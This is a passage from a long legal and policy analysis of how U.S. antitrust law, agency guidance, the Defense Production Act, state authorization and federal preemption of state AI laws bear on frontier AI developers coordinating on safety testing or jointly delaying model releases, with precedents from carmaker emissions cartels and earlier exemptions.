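On February 23, 2026, the Justice Department and the FTC, now chaired by Ferguson, asked the public what new guidelines should cover. The Justice Department's announcement gave algorithmic pricing, data sharing and labor collaborations as examples. It did not mention AI safety, but several commenters did, including the International Center for Law & Economics. The Competitive Enterprise Institute (2026) asked for "clear antitrust safe harbors" for work on AI safety and cybersecurity.

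The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz proposed thresholds based on market share and concentration, and argued that startups would fall well below them (a16z, 2026). The usual measure of concentration, the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, is the sum of the squares of the companies' market shares. Four equal companies would score 4 × 25², or 2,500, and the agencies' merger guidelines treat anything above 1,800 as highly concentrated. Such thresholds make sense for ordinary business, but they would give the least assurance to the few large developers whose models cause the most concern.

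A safe harbor for particular activities would suit AI safety better. Several antitrust experts on a panel run by the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, wanted safe harbors back when the Chamber asked them about the new guidelines. According to the Chamber's *The Prompt* (2026), one wanted to revive a 1996 statement on exchanges of price and cost information in health care. That statement protected surveys run by a third party if the data were more than three months old and came from at least five providers, with no provider dominating the result.

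AI developers could likewise use a third party to pass on a description of a dangerous capability without naming the model or its release date. The other conditions would work poorly for AI. There are so few frontier developers that rivals could often guess whose model had failed, and a warning about a dangerous model may be useless after three months.

The agencies were still updating their guidelines on July 1 and appear not to have published new ones by early December. In September a senior American official said enforcers needed to hear more about possible AI safety collaborations before deciding whether these were a problem, according to Law360's *EU Antitrust Chief Says AI Competition Mitigates Risk*. The companies could respond by describing a specific plan.

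### Asking the agencies about a specific plan

A company can ask the Antitrust Division for a business review letter, which states whether the division intends to challenge the company's proposed conduct. The program had been inactive since 2021, but Morrison Foerster's *Better to Ask for Permission or Roll the Enforcement Dice?* (2026) reported that Dina Kallay, a senior division official, announced its return on July 8, 2026.

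The division issued more than 150 letters between 1991 and 2021, or about five a year, and generally took three to six months to respond. Morrison Foerster warned that staff shortages could now make it slower. Six months is as long as the pause the Future of Life Institute requested in 2023. But the agencies can move faster. Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, they promised to answer requests related to the emergency within seven days of receiving the information they needed.

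The applicant has to hand over all relevant data, and the division can still decline to give an opinion. A favorable letter states only the division's present intentions, which it can revise. Even so, the letter is valuable to executives worried about prison because, according to the department's rules, it has never criminally prosecuted a company after giving it such a letter, provided the company disclosed everything honestly.

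The department normally publishes the request and its reply, although a company can ask it to keep sensitive supporting documents confidential. Customers and smaller developers would therefore learn much more than from the secret notices under the CATS Act.

The FTC has a similar procedure for advisory opinions. The commissioners can answer novel questions or ones of significant public interest, while the staff answer the rest. If the commissioners later withdraw their opinion, the FTC won't act against a company for relying on it in good faith, as long as the company disclosed the facts and promptly stops the conduct. A staff opinion doesn't bind the commissioners.

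Applying to the FTC would not help the companies avoid an unsympathetic administration. Ferguson has already questioned their motives, and Law360's *FTC Chair Defends Overlapping Antitrust Authorities* described a Supreme Court decision that left the FTC as beholden to the White House as the Justice Department.

A request would be most likely to succeed if the companies started with something modest, such as a joint testing laboratory whose staff never see release schedules. They could wait to ask about delaying releases until the laboratory had shown that it could identify dangerous models. A request to approve an open-ended pause would probably fail, because the agencies would be promising to ignore what might be a per se violation.

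Talks about safety are easier to approve than commitments, and even Hanley and Rao, who oppose an exemption, accepted structured talks. The companies could reduce the legal risk of such talks by publishing an agenda, inviting a government observer and keeping minutes. They don't need an agency's approval to take these precautions, though an agency could confirm in a review letter that they are enough.

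### Joint research and standards bodies

Congress has already reduced the antitrust risk of joint research. Under the National Cooperative Research and Production Act, courts must judge a qualifying joint venture under the rule of reason. If its members also notify the Justice Department and the FTC within 90 days of signing their agreement, a successful plaintiff can recover only actual damages instead of triple damages. Both protections extend to claims under similar state laws.

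Felstead argues that well-drafted safety projects could qualify, since the act covers experiments, prototype testing and the exchange of research information. For example, two developers could register a project to test whether their models deceive evaluators, and start work immediately. The government would publish a notice of the project's members and aims, but nobody would have to approve the project.

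The act doesn't protect agreements to restrict output, so it wouldn't protect a joint decision to withhold finished models. It also doesn't cover most limits on research that members do outside the venture, so it wouldn't protect a typical pause in training either. Felstead suggests amending it to allow restrictions that demonstrably reduce a risk, if the process is transparent, temporary and open to review. That would be a narrower change than the CATS Act's delay clause, but it would still need a vote in Congress.

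A 2004 amendment extended similar protection to organizations that write voluntary standards. To qualify, an organization needs open procedures, a balance of interests, an appeals process and decisions by consensus. The Frontier Model Forum probably wouldn't qualify in its present form, because only frontier developers can join and their officials sit on its board.

The amendment protects the organization but expressly excludes the companies that take part. This weakens Felstead's suggestion that an auditor running a coordinated pause might qualify as a standards body. The auditor could get review under the rule of reason, but the statute would not protect the developers whose agreement caused the pause.

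A company can also use a safety standard to harm a competitor. In *American Society of Mechanical Engineers v. Hydrolevel* (1982), officials of a company that made safety devices for boilers used their positions in a standards society to obtain a letter suggesting that a rival's device was unsafe. The company's salespeople showed the letter to customers. The Supreme Court held the society itself liable. An AI standards body would need enough independent members to stop a large developer from doing the same to a startup.

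### Agreements under the Defense Production Act

The Defense Production Act of 1950 already contains an antitrust defense that could apply to some joint delays. Section 708 lets the president approve voluntary agreements between companies to help provide for the national defense, which the act defines to include the protection of critical infrastructure. The developers in the earlier example, whose three models could break into water utilities, could plausibly ask for such an agreement.

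The government has much more control here than it would under the CATS Act. It must find that conditions may pose a direct threat to national defense or preparedness. After consulting the chair of the FTC, the attorney general must then find that an arrangement that restricts competition less would not achieve the same purpose. Federal officials monitor how the companies carry out the agreement.

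In return, the companies get a defense against suits under federal and state antitrust law, which is more than any guideline or review letter offers. A plaintiff can defeat this defense by showing that a company acted in order to violate those laws.

In August 2020, about five months after the president declared the pandemic a national emergency, the Federal Emergency Management Agency used Section 708 to approve an agreement on making and distributing medical supplies. That agreement was meant to get more supplies to the places that needed them. An agreement to withhold a product would be a new use of the law. A short delay while utilities repaired a known flaw would be much easier to justify than a general slowdown of AI research.

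The main obstacle is political. The companies can't invoke Section 708 on their own, and would need help from an administration that has called their bid for an exemption "moat-digging".

### Authorization by a state

A state can also authorize conduct that federal antitrust law would otherwise forbid. In *Parker v. Brown* (1943), a raisin producer challenged a California program that limited sales to raise prices. Growers shipped more than 90% of the crop out of state, so most of the people paying more lived outside California. The Supreme Court upheld the program anyway, because Congress had not intended the Sherman Act to restrain the states. Lawyers call this protection state-action immunity.

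Private companies can use the immunity if they satisfy two tests, which the Court set out in *California Retail Liquor Dealers Association v. Midcal Aluminum* (1980):

- **Clear state policy.** The state must have deliberately chosen to replace competition with something else. A law that merely encouraged AI developers to "cooperate on safety" would probably be too vague. It should say that they may agree to delay models under specified conditions.
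- **Active state supervision.** State officials must review what the companies actually do. In *Midcal*, California required wine producers to set resale prices but never examined whether the prices were reasonable, so the scheme failed this test.

Later cases tightened the supervision requirement. In *FTC v. Ticor Title Insurance* (1992), insurers filed joint rates that took effect unless state officials objected, and the officials barely checked some of them. The Supreme Court held that the power to object was not enough. In *North Carolina State Board of Dental Examiners v. FTC* (2015), the Court added that the supervisor must be able to veto or change a decision and must not be a participant in the market. A state therefore could not copy the CATS Act, which lets companies begin a delay after sending a notice that nobody has to answer.

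*Any State Can Make AI Safety Cooperation Legal* (Feldman, Xiao and Dagher, 2026) argues that state governments can already let AI companies coordinate on safety without violating federal antitrust law. Its basic point is sound. Immunity granted this way would also stop private suits under the Sherman Act, which a Justice Department letter can't do.

It is less clear that one state could authorize a nationwide pause. California could cite *Parker* and point out that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all have their headquarters there. A court might be more skeptical if a small state with no frontier developer offered to authorize one.

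The immunity also comes from the Supreme Court's reading of federal law, so it doesn't override other states' antitrust laws. If California approved a pause, Texas could still sue under Texas law on behalf of Texan customers. Two hospital systems on the border of Tennessee and Virginia faced a version of this problem, and sought approval from both states to merge into Ballad Health in 2018.

Supervision would be expensive as well. State officials would have to understand the test results, decide whether each delay was necessary, and keep checking whether it still was. Few states employ people who can do this. The FTC has criticized state supervision of merged hospitals partly because prices can rise when the oversight ends.

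The companies' own lobbying could also remove this option. If Congress overrode state AI laws as broadly as some in the industry want, a state might lose the power to authorize the cooperation.

### A law that orders the pause

A statute that required developers to stop at specified thresholds would remove most of the antitrust problem, because obeying a law is not an agreement with rivals.

The Supreme Court applied this reasoning in *Fisher v. City of Berkeley* (1986). Landlords claimed that the city's rent ceilings violated the Sherman Act. If the landlords had agreed on the same rents among themselves, they would have been fixing prices. But the city had imposed the ceilings, so there was no agreement for the act to prohibit.

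The law would have to set the limit itself or have officials set it. If it told developers to negotiate the limit among themselves, they would again be making an agreement that needed some other protection. Even under a legal limit, developers could violate Section 1 by secretly agreeing to stop earlier or for longer than the law required.

Such a statute offers the strongest public oversight, because legislators would have to defend the threshold in public and officials would enforce it. It would probably also take the longest. Felstead called action by Congress the cleanest solution and the least likely in the near term.

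### What the Chamber's antitrust experts preferred

In November 2026 the U.S. Chamber of Commerce asked its antitrust panel how the law should treat competing AI companies that agree safety requires slowing or coordinating the rollout of new capabilities. The Chamber's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) offered the experts two positions. One was that existing law can already separate genuine safety cooperation from collusion, so no exemption is needed. The other was that "an exemption or guidance is needed".

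The wording was awkward because the second position combined two very different remedies. An expert who wanted guidance but opposed an exemption could reasonably have chosen either position. Some experts said that both positions were partly right or that neither quite fitted.

The most common answer was to reject an exemption but welcome guidance. Two experts recommended business review letters, though one of them wished to have more confidence in today's agencies. Among those who wanted no special treatment, one preferred to regulate AI before it causes harm, and another thought a standards organization might be enough. One answer accepted "an exemption or guidance" for explicit coordination, to avoid a slippery slope.

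The Chamber concluded that "virtually no one" wanted Congress to write a special exemption. It quoted seven anonymous answers but did not give the number of respondents, so readers can't tell how large the majority was. The Chamber had also picked the panel. Its members include former senior enforcers from seven administrations, whose experience is a good reason to take their opinions about antitrust law seriously but doesn't make them authorities on how dangerous AI is or whether a slowdown would help.

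The experts also disagreed about a legal point that the agencies can't settle through guidance. One thought the rule of reason could handle "legitimate cooperation". Another objected to weighing lost competition against safety at all, because the *Professional Engineers* decision arguably forbids it. If that objection is right, the agencies could decline to sue over a slowdown but couldn't make it legal.

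### Who could still sue

Guidance does not bind private plaintiffs or the states, so even a company with a favorable review letter could face a class action. The company might also be sued before it receives the letter. The subscribers sued in September, long before the Justice Department could have answered a typical request.

Guidance would still reduce the risk. It would make a criminal case much less likely, and judges sometimes find the agencies' reasoning persuasive. If the government never sues, private plaintiffs also have no final judgment in its favor to use as evidence in their own cases.

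That is probably enough for joint testing and warnings about dangerous capabilities, but a joint delay needs protection from lawsuits by private plaintiffs and states. Only an agreement under the Defense Production Act comes close to providing that protection without a new law.

The table compares the options as ways of permitting a joint slowdown.

| Option | Speed | Certainty | Who could still sue | Public oversight |
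|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agency guidelines | No date set for new ones | Low | States and private plaintiffs; federal agencies if the conduct falls outside the guidelines | Public comment on the guidelines, no review of each plan |
| Review letter or FTC opinion | Usually 3–6 months for a review letter | Low | States and private plaintiffs; federal agencies if they change their position | Agency review, usually with a published reply |
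| Registered research venture | Immediate | Very low, because the act excludes most pauses | Everyone | Published notice, no approval |
| Standards body | Probably months or years | Low, because member companies are not protected | Everyone | Open procedures, if the body qualifies |
| Defense Production Act agreement | Months, if the administration wants it | Fairly high, but untested for a slowdown | Anyone, but the companies would have a strong defense | Federal approval and monitoring |
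| State authorization | Needs a state law, then review of each plan | Moderate | Other states and their residents, under their own laws; anyone if supervision is weak | Continuing state supervision |
| Statute ordering a pause | Probably slowest | High | Few plaintiffs, unless companies agree to go beyond the law | Legislature sets the limits and officials enforce them |

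## Who would gain from an exemption?

Critics of an antitrust exemption think it would mostly benefit the companies asking for it. They argue that leading developers who slow down together would keep their lead, spend less on training new models and feel less pressure to cut prices. Outsiders could not easily tell whether the companies had delayed a model because it was dangerous or because the delay was profitable, and Congress would struggle to repeal the exemption.

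The criticism comes from both left and right. Hanley and Rao called the request a ruse in the *Washington Monthly*, under the heading "The Monopolized Economy". *Against AI Regulatory Capture* (2026), published by the conservative opinion site The Patriot Post, included a demand that the companies "stop pretending antitrust law has to be suspended". The Trump administration made a similar charge in its "moat-digging" remark.

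The objection doesn't depend on the companies lying. Stan pointed out that even the subscribers suing the companies do not allege that the companies' safety concerns are fake. A developer may honestly fear its next model and still prefer a remedy that protects its profits. The claim that the safety concerns are a ruse is therefore harder to prove than the rest of the objection.

### Whether the leaders would stay ahead

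Anthropic had a lot to protect when Amodei called for a slowdown. Karpf noted that the company was beating OpenAI, had managed to turn a profit two quarters in a row and was boasting of a potential market of $30 trillion.

Leads in this industry are short. The OECD, an organization of mostly wealthy countries, tracks which developers offer the best combinations of quality and price. The number of developers in this group rose from two to eight in three years, with newcomers from both the United States and China, and developers typically kept their place for only a few months. A company that expects to lose its lead within months would gain a lot from an agreement that prevented that loss.

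In *AI Is not a Natural Monopoly*, Goldstein and Salib (2026) reject some economists' prediction that a few companies will dominate AI even without an exemption, and the OECD's figures support them. As they summarize it, the case for the prediction is that training a model is expensive but answering a question is cheap, and that more users supply more training data, which leads to better models and still more users. If Goldstein and Salib are right, an exemption looks worse, because it would weaken competition that might otherwise last.

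How much a slowdown protects the leader depends on its terms. Suppose company A is six months ahead of company B and agrees to a one-year pause:

- If both stop today, A is still six months ahead when they start again.
- If they agree only that neither will go beyond A's current level, B catches up after six months and they end the year level.
- If B never signs, B ends the year six months ahead.

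The best reply to the argument that an exemption would entrench the American leaders is that Chinese developers, whom Meserole put about four to six months behind in June, could overtake them during a one-year pause. Hoffman (2026), in *An 'AI OPEC' is unlikely*, doubted that AI companies would form anything like the oil exporters' cartel. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta did not want to join one, and Hoffman thought cutthroat competition came naturally to technology executives. Zuckerberg's refusal is the better reason, because carmakers also compete hard and some of them have still colluded.

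The reply is weaker if outsiders can't compete freely. Some American customers won't send confidential data to a Chinese company. Amodei also wants to keep advanced chips from China, and Parekh described him and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, as on opposite sides all year over China and open-source AI. The security case for chip controls is serious, but American developers would also risk much less by slowing down if the government was holding back their Chinese rivals.

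Techdirt quoted a press report that executives at Nvidia, Microsoft, Google and Meta also feared tighter government restrictions would entrench Anthropic and OpenAI as market leaders. Several of these companies make open-source models or sell hardware to businesses that use such models, so they had their own reasons to object. But Google is also a frontier developer, and its concern suggests that the leading developers would not all gain equally from a slowdown.

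### What a delay would cost and save

Delay can be expensive for a developer. In an essay quoted by Willison (2026), Dean Ball, a former AI adviser in the Trump White House, argued that developers have only a few months after a model's release to earn back their costs before competitors catch up and profit margins shrink. He wrote that "Every week of delay is eating into the narrow window", and that nobody builds $100 billion data centers to serve the hundred companies that the government allows to use a model.

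Ball was objecting to government limits on access to new models, not to an antitrust exemption. But his argument counts against Hanley and Rao's, because the companies would be unlikely to use a slowdown as a ruse when it would hurt them this much.

Ball's argument applies best to a company that waits while its rivals don't. If all the leading companies wait, their existing models stay at the frontier and can keep earning money.

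Developers could profit from agreeing to skip a model if their customers kept paying. Suppose, using invented numbers, that each developer releases a new model every six months, spends $5 billion training each one and takes in $1 billion a month. Over a year, it takes in $12 billion, spends $10 billion and makes $2 billion. If all the developers agree to skip one model and their customers keep paying, each developer spends only $5 billion and its profit rises to $7 billion. The customers pay the same for an older product, which is roughly the harm that the subscribers allege in their lawsuit.

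Now suppose the skipped model would have attracted enough new customers to double revenue in the second half of the year. The developer would then have taken in $18 billion and made a profit of $8 billion, so skipping the model costs it $1 billion.

A joint slowdown is therefore more likely to be profitable if new models mostly take customers from rivals than if they mostly bring new customers into the market. The data centers Ball mentions make financial sense only if the market keeps growing quickly, so a long pause would probably hurt the leading companies now. That could change as the market matures, and they could still use an exemption that had no expiry date.

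The claim that a slowdown would keep prices high is less certain. Developers could still cut the prices of their existing models during a pause, and two companies with equally good models would have little but price to compete on. But a few sellers with no new products coming may find it easy to match one another's prices without agreeing to. The OECD found that better models have been arriving at lower prices, and a pause would interrupt at least part of that improvement.

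### The American carmakers' smog case

An antitrust expert on the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's panel opposed an exemption because of the "long history of industry collaborations setting anticompetitive standards" in the name of safety. Two cases against carmakers show how this can happen.

The US government had encouraged carmakers to work together on devices that reduce exhaust pollution. In January 1969 the Justice Department sued General Motors, Ford, Chrysler, American Motors and their trade association, accusing them of using this cooperation to hold the devices back. It alleged that they had been "hindering and delaying" the technology as far back as 1953, according to Time's *Autos cooperation or conspiracy*. The central charge, quoted in Nader's *Smelly Business*, was that the companies conspired to "eliminate all competition among themselves" in developing and installing pollution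 equipment.

The carmakers had agreed in 1955 to share their pollution patents without charge, so a company couldn't get ahead of the others by inventing a better device. The government alleged that they had also agreed on when to install devices and had tried, for example, to put off exhaust controls in California until the 1967 models. In 1964 the state approved devices from independent manufacturers. Faced with this competition, the carmakers managed to fit their own devices to the 1966 models, which showed that the longer delay was unnecessary.

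The case never went to trial. The automakers accepted a court order on October 29, 1969, according to the U.S. District Court for the Central District of California's *Modified Final Judgment* (1982). They paid no fine, and the court did not find that they had colluded, so the case is weaker evidence than its reputation suggests. The order barred them from sharing confidential emission technology and from presenting a united front to regulators, according to the Environmental Law Reporter's *United States v. Motor Vehicle Mfrs. Ass'n of the United States* (1981). It also required them to license their pollution-control patents to others for free.

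Antitrust law did little to repair the damage. In *In re Multidistrict Vehicle Air Pollution*, private plaintiffs asked the courts to make the carmakers fit better equipment to cars already on the road. The companies argued that the courts should only prevent future violations, which the 1969 order already did. In 1976 an appeals court refused to order the refitting. By 1981 the Justice Department had even agreed to let some of the order's restrictions lapse, but a judge blocked this because the department had not filed the explanation the law requires.

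### The German carmakers' case

The European case is better evidence because the companies admitted taking part. Diesel engines produce nitrogen oxides, and carmakers can remove most of these by injecting a liquid called AdBlue into the exhaust. More AdBlue cleans the exhaust better but requires a bigger tank or more frequent refills.

Between 2009 and 2014, Daimler, BMW and the Volkswagen Group held regular technical meetings about using this method to meet new European emission limits, according to the law firm Ashurst. The subject was legitimate, but the companies also agreed on the sizes of their AdBlue tanks and exchanged commercially sensitive information, as JURIST's *European Commission imposes €875 million fine on BMW, Volkswagen* (2021) reports. Each could then be confident that the others would not clean exhaust better than the law required, although all had the technology to do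 so.

In July 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen €502 million and BMW about €373 million, according to La Prensa Latina's *EU fines BMW and Volkswagen 875 million euros for breaching antitrust rules*. Daimler paid nothing because it had told the Commission about the cartel. Kramer Levin's *Car emissions case* reports that the Commission reduced the fines by 20% because it had never before punished a cartel solely for restricting technical development.

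Neither case closely resembles an AI slowdown. The carmakers held back technology that made their products safer, whereas AI developers would hold back the dangerous product itself. An agreement that no developer will test its models more thoroughly than a shared standard requires would be closer to the carmakers' case. Such a standard could reduce safety while appearing to promote it, though it may sound less worrying than a pause in training.

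The CATS Act's delay clause also covers agreements to limit testing, though its purpose requirement should rule out most of them. Such an agreement could be justified if the test itself were dangerous, as OpenAI's hacking test proved to be in July. Congress could protect agreements to postpone dangerous tests without protecting agreements to lower testing standards.

### Telling caution from collusion

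The German cartel lasted five years, and the Commission found out about it from one of the companies involved. Companies confess to cartels partly because the first to do so can avoid a fine. An exemption would weaken that incentive, since a company that believes its agreement is legal would see no reason to confess.

ProMarket raised a similar concern about a coalition of companies formed in response to the security risks of Anthropic's Claude Mythos model. It warned that the coalition must not become "a front for an illegal cartel" and noted that some critics saw the alarm about Mythos as marketing.

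Supporters of the CATS Act can reply that the companies would have the burden of proof. But that helps only if somebody sues, and the bill's secret notices could keep customers from learning of a joint delay.

Too much suspicion can also do harm. The International Center for Law & Economics argues that the main harm from legal uncertainty is the collaborations it prevents, which nobody can observe. Stopping developers from delaying a model that can disable a power grid could do far more harm than allowing an unnecessary 60-day delay. This justifies some leniency towards short delays backed by evidence that outsiders can check. It is a much weaker argument for an open-ended pause, because the harm from a mistaken pause grows every month.

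### What happened to earlier exemptions

Insurers got their exemption in 1945, a year after the Supreme Court ruled that federal antitrust law applied to them. For decades they used it to set premiums together through organizations called rating bureaus, under state supervision. Their best justification, that a small insurer has too few customers to estimate how often houses burn down, supported sharing claims records but not agreeing on premiums.

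Around 1990, the largest rating bureau began to replace its recommended premiums with estimates of the cost of claims, but insurers kept their exemption. Congress did not end it for health insurers until January 2021, and still let them pool past claims data. Other insurers still have the full exemption.

The insurance exemption lasted a long time, but it may not have raised prices much. The Congressional Budget Office expected in 2009 that ending it for health insurers would have little effect on premiums, partly because state laws already banned much of the same conduct. State law would offer less protection under the CATS Act, which is meant to exempt companies from state antitrust laws too.

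Some disputes over the farmers' exemption of 1922 are closer to an AI slowdown, because farmers used the exemption to defend cutting production. Between 2003 and 2010, a program of American dairy cooperatives paid farmers to send more than 500,000 cows to slaughter, which reduced the supply of milk. Consumers sued, and the defendants agreed in 2016 to pay $52 million without admitting wrongdoing. In a case about potatoes, a federal judge in Idaho concluded in 2011 that the exemption does not protect agreements to plant less. The judge reasoned that farmers' freedom to grow more when prices rise is an important safeguard against abuse of the exemption. The CATS Act's delay clause would remove a similar safeguard by letting AI developers agree to develop less.

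The best statistical evidence concerns joint research. Duso, Röller and Seldeslachts (2014), in *Collusion Through Joint R&D*, studied ventures that companies had registered under the American law on cooperative research. They reasoned that members should gain market share if a venture lowers their costs, but lose customers to outsiders if they use it to collude and raise prices. Ventures between companies that didn't compete seemed to make them more efficient. But when direct competitors formed large networks by joining several of the same ventures, the results pointed to collusion that harmed consumers.

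OpenAI, Anthropic and Google compete directly but already work together in more than one way. This gives regulators a reason to look at all their joint projects as a whole, though it is not evidence of collusion.

The CATS Act's sharing clause resembles joint research and the pooling of claims data, which can be useful if regulators watch for collusion, but its delay clause resembles the production cuts that the judge in Idaho refused to protect.

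Congress could keep an exemption from outlasting its purpose by adding an expiry date, which the CATS Act lacks. One of the Chamber's experts preferred agency guidance because agencies can amend or withdraw it more easily than Congress can change a statute.

### How a safety pact would differ from a cartel

In a comment for the Mercatus Center, Alden Abbott, a former general counsel of the FTC, suggested several warning signs of a cartel, including limits on output, coordinated prices, exclusion of rivals and suppressed innovation. A joint slowdown limits output and innovation on purpose, so regulators couldn't use those two signs to tell a safety pact from a cartel. They would have to look at the details of the agreement.

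| What to check | More like a safety pact | More like a cartel |
|---|---|---|
| Why the delay starts | A model fails a test by an independent evaluator | The members decide that the market needs a break |
| When it ends | On a set date, or when the developer fixes the problem | When the members agree to end it |
| Whether a member can be more careful | It can always test more or wait longer | The pact limits testing or safeguards |
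| What the members discuss | The danger and how to fix it | Prices, customers and future products |
| How the pact treats outsiders | They can join on equal terms or stay out | Members try to cut off their chips, computing power or customers |

The German case shows how fine the distinction can be. The Commission told the carmakers that they could standardize the opening for filling the AdBlue tank and jointly develop software to control the dose. A standard opening is convenient for drivers and doesn't limit how clean a car can be, whereas a standard tank size can. AI developers could agree on a common format for reporting failed tests, but they shouldn't agree on a maximum amount of testing.

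Congress could also make an exemption less profitable. The smog settlement required carmakers to license their pollution patents for free, and an exemption could similarly require the members of a pact to share their safety methods with any developer for free. Smaller competitors could then catch up on safety during the delay, so the leaders would gain less from it.

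## Preemption of state AI laws and what the companies asked for

AI companies were asking the federal government for preemption more than a year before OpenAI raised the antitrust question with Congress. Republicans in Congress tried and failed twice in 2025 to override state AI laws. By mid-2026 OpenAI was recommending three state laws to Congress as a model, while still asking Congress to make the federal version the only one.

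### What preemption would do to California's SB 53

Most of the federal proposals would affect SB 53, California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act. Konnath (2025), in *Newsom Signs AI Law Requiring Guardrails, More Disclosures*, reported that Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on September 29, 2025. Its main duties apply to developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. These companies must:

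- publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, and follow it
- publish a report on each new frontier model they release
- report critical safety incidents to the state, usually within 15 days
- protect employees who warn about catastrophic dangers

The state attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation. SB 53 also began the planning of CalCompute, a public computing cluster.

Preemption is express when Congress specifies in a statute which state laws it displaces. Such statutes often include a savings clause, which lists the state laws that stay in force, and lawyers then argue about the statute's wording.

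Preemption is implied when a federal statute doesn't mention state law but a court finds that the two can't coexist. The court may decide that Congress regulated the subject so fully that states can't add their own rules, which is called field preemption. Or it may find a conflict, because a company can't obey both laws or because the state law would defeat the purpose of the federal one. If Congress banned developers from describing a flaw in public and California required them to describe it, the federal ban would override California's rule. SB 53 makes such conflicts unlikely, because it lets developers leave out details to protect national security or comply with federal law. Congress also hasn't passed a frontier safety statute that could conflict with SB 53, so for now the whole law stands.

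If Congress required developers to report incidents within 30 days, California could keep its 15-day deadline if the federal rule were a floor, but a ceiling would bar the state from setting any deadline shorter than 30 days.

A moratorium stops states from making or enforcing AI laws for a set period, and Congress can pass one without any federal deadline. Under a moratorium, SB 53 would remain law, but California couldn't enforce its main duties until the period ended.

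| Federal law | Frameworks and model reports | 15-day incident reports | Employee protections | CalCompute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Floor | Survive | Survive | Survive | Survives |
| Ceiling on frontier safety rules | Fall where they demand more than federal law | Fall if the federal deadline is longer | Depends on whether the ceiling covers them | Survives |
| Field preemption of frontier safety | Fall | Fall | Uncertain | Survives |
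| Moratorium on AI laws | Unenforceable | Unenforceable | Probably unenforceable, because they apply only to AI developers | Survives |

### The failed attempts of 2025

In March 2025, while the White House was preparing an AI Action Plan, OpenAI sent it a proposal under which developers would voluntarily work with the federal government on testing their models in return for relief from state rules. OpenAI complained that state legislatures were considering 781 AI bills. The trade would have benefited the companies by replacing duties that a state could enforce with a partnership that companies could decline to join.

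In May, the House of Representatives went further and passed a budget bill that would have barred states from enforcing most laws on AI models and automated decision systems for ten years, with exceptions for laws that treat AI like any other technology. The bill contained no federal safety rules to replace the state laws. California had not yet passed SB 53, but the moratorium would have prevented the state from enforcing that law's main requirements until 2035.

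The Senate can pass a budget bill with a simple majority, but only if its provisions affect spending or revenue. Senate Republicans therefore rewrote the moratorium as a condition on federal broadband money. Senators Marsha Blackburn and Ted Cruz then negotiated a five-year version with more exceptions, but Blackburn abandoned it. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99–1 to remove the moratorium, as the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* recounts. Support for state regulation was weaker than that margin suggests, since Cruz, who had led the effort to pass the moratorium, also voted to remove it after the deal collapsed.

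Supporters tried again to preempt state AI laws through the defense policy bill that Congress was finishing in December. *Republicans drop Trump-ordered block on state AI laws from defense bill* reports that Republican leaders left the measure out, although the president had asked for it. John Thune, the Senate majority leader, called it "controversial" and suggested that a compromise might let states keep some of their power over AI.

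### The executive order and the White House framework

On December 11, 2025, President Trump signed an executive order against state AI laws. A president can't override a state law by order alone, so the order relied on lawsuits and money.

The order told the Justice Department to set up a task force to sue states over their AI laws, partly on the theory that these laws unconstitutionally burden interstate commerce. That argument has been harder to win since *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), in which the Supreme Court upheld a California rule on the treatment of pigs even though most of the farmers it affected were in other states. SB 53 also affects companies outside California, but it doesn't favor local ones, and a court would probably need more than a nationwide effect to strike it down.

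The order also required the Commerce Department to list "onerous" state AI laws and to withhold some broadband funds from the states that had them. It required other agencies to consider similar conditions on their own grants. The Senate had removed a similar condition five months earlier, so a state that lost money could argue that the administration was imposing terms Congress had rejected.

A legal threat can frighten legislators into dropping a bill even without a court victory, but this one didn't stop the largest states from regulating frontier models. New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the RAISE Act, a law similar to SB 53, just over a week after Trump's order, and Illinois followed with SB 315 in 2026.

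The administration still needed a statute, and in March 2026 the White House gave Congress a framework for one. According to Biometric Update's *Senate Republicans press national AI framework to preempt states*, the framework calls on Congress to replace state AI laws that impose "undue burdens" with a minimally burdensome national standard. States could still enforce general laws, including those that protect children and consumers or prevent fraud, and would keep control over data center zoning and their own use of AI. But they could not regulate AI development, which the White House called "an inherently interstate phenomenon".

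This plan would preempt almost all of SB 53's important duties, because the law regulates development and applies only to AI companies. The child-safety exception wouldn't preserve them, because SB 53 has nothing to do with children.

Axios' *AI+ Government* (2026) reported a week after the framework came out that Republicans were still divided over children's online safety, copyright and data centers. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, hoped Congress would pass a bill that year.

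### Reverse federalism

In June, OpenAI published its own plan, which it called "reverse federalism", in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (OpenAI, 2026). States would pass matching laws on frontier safety, and Congress would turn their common parts into a national law. Congress would then bar states from regulating the same risks.

The three laws OpenAI chose as the model already had much in common. According to *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action* (Lehane, 2026), California established the basic disclosures, New York showed that another state could adopt them, and Illinois added independent checks.

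The version of New York's law that the legislature passed in June 2025 barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Hochul negotiated changes that removed this ban, the bill's strictest rule, and brought the text closer to California's SB 53. New York kept a shorter deadline for reporting incidents, 72 hours compared with 15 days in California.

In its blueprint, OpenAI called the state laws a "foundation" for federal legislation, "not its endpoint". It wanted Congress to add yearly independent audits and security requirements for model weights (the learned numbers that make a model work). It also wanted federal experts to test the most capable models before release. States would keep their powers over electricity, the environment, AI education and the protection of young people.

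Semafor described the plan as a notable departure from earlier Republican attempts to override state laws. A moratorium would have removed the state rules, whereas this plan would keep most of them as federal law. But states would still lose the ability to add frontier safety rules of their own. Illinois could add audits in 2026 because no federal law stopped it from going beyond California. Once Congress had made its version exclusive, a state that wanted a new rule would have to persuade Congress to adopt it.

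Even before then, Lehane, OpenAI's policy chief, didn't want states to experiment much. In his July post, he warned them against "policy creep" beyond the shared elements and said they should leave national security risks and highly technical reviews to federal experts.

In the June blueprint, OpenAI also asked policymakers for "legal certainty" so that frontier developers could share threat intelligence, testing methods and lessons from incidents. This was an early version of the request it brought to Congress in September. The blueprint didn't mention antitrust law by name, and its examples covered only sharing information, not agreeing to delay a model. But OpenAI was already asking for both preemption and legal room to cooperate in the same document, three months before the argument over a slowdown began.

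### Testing without a veto

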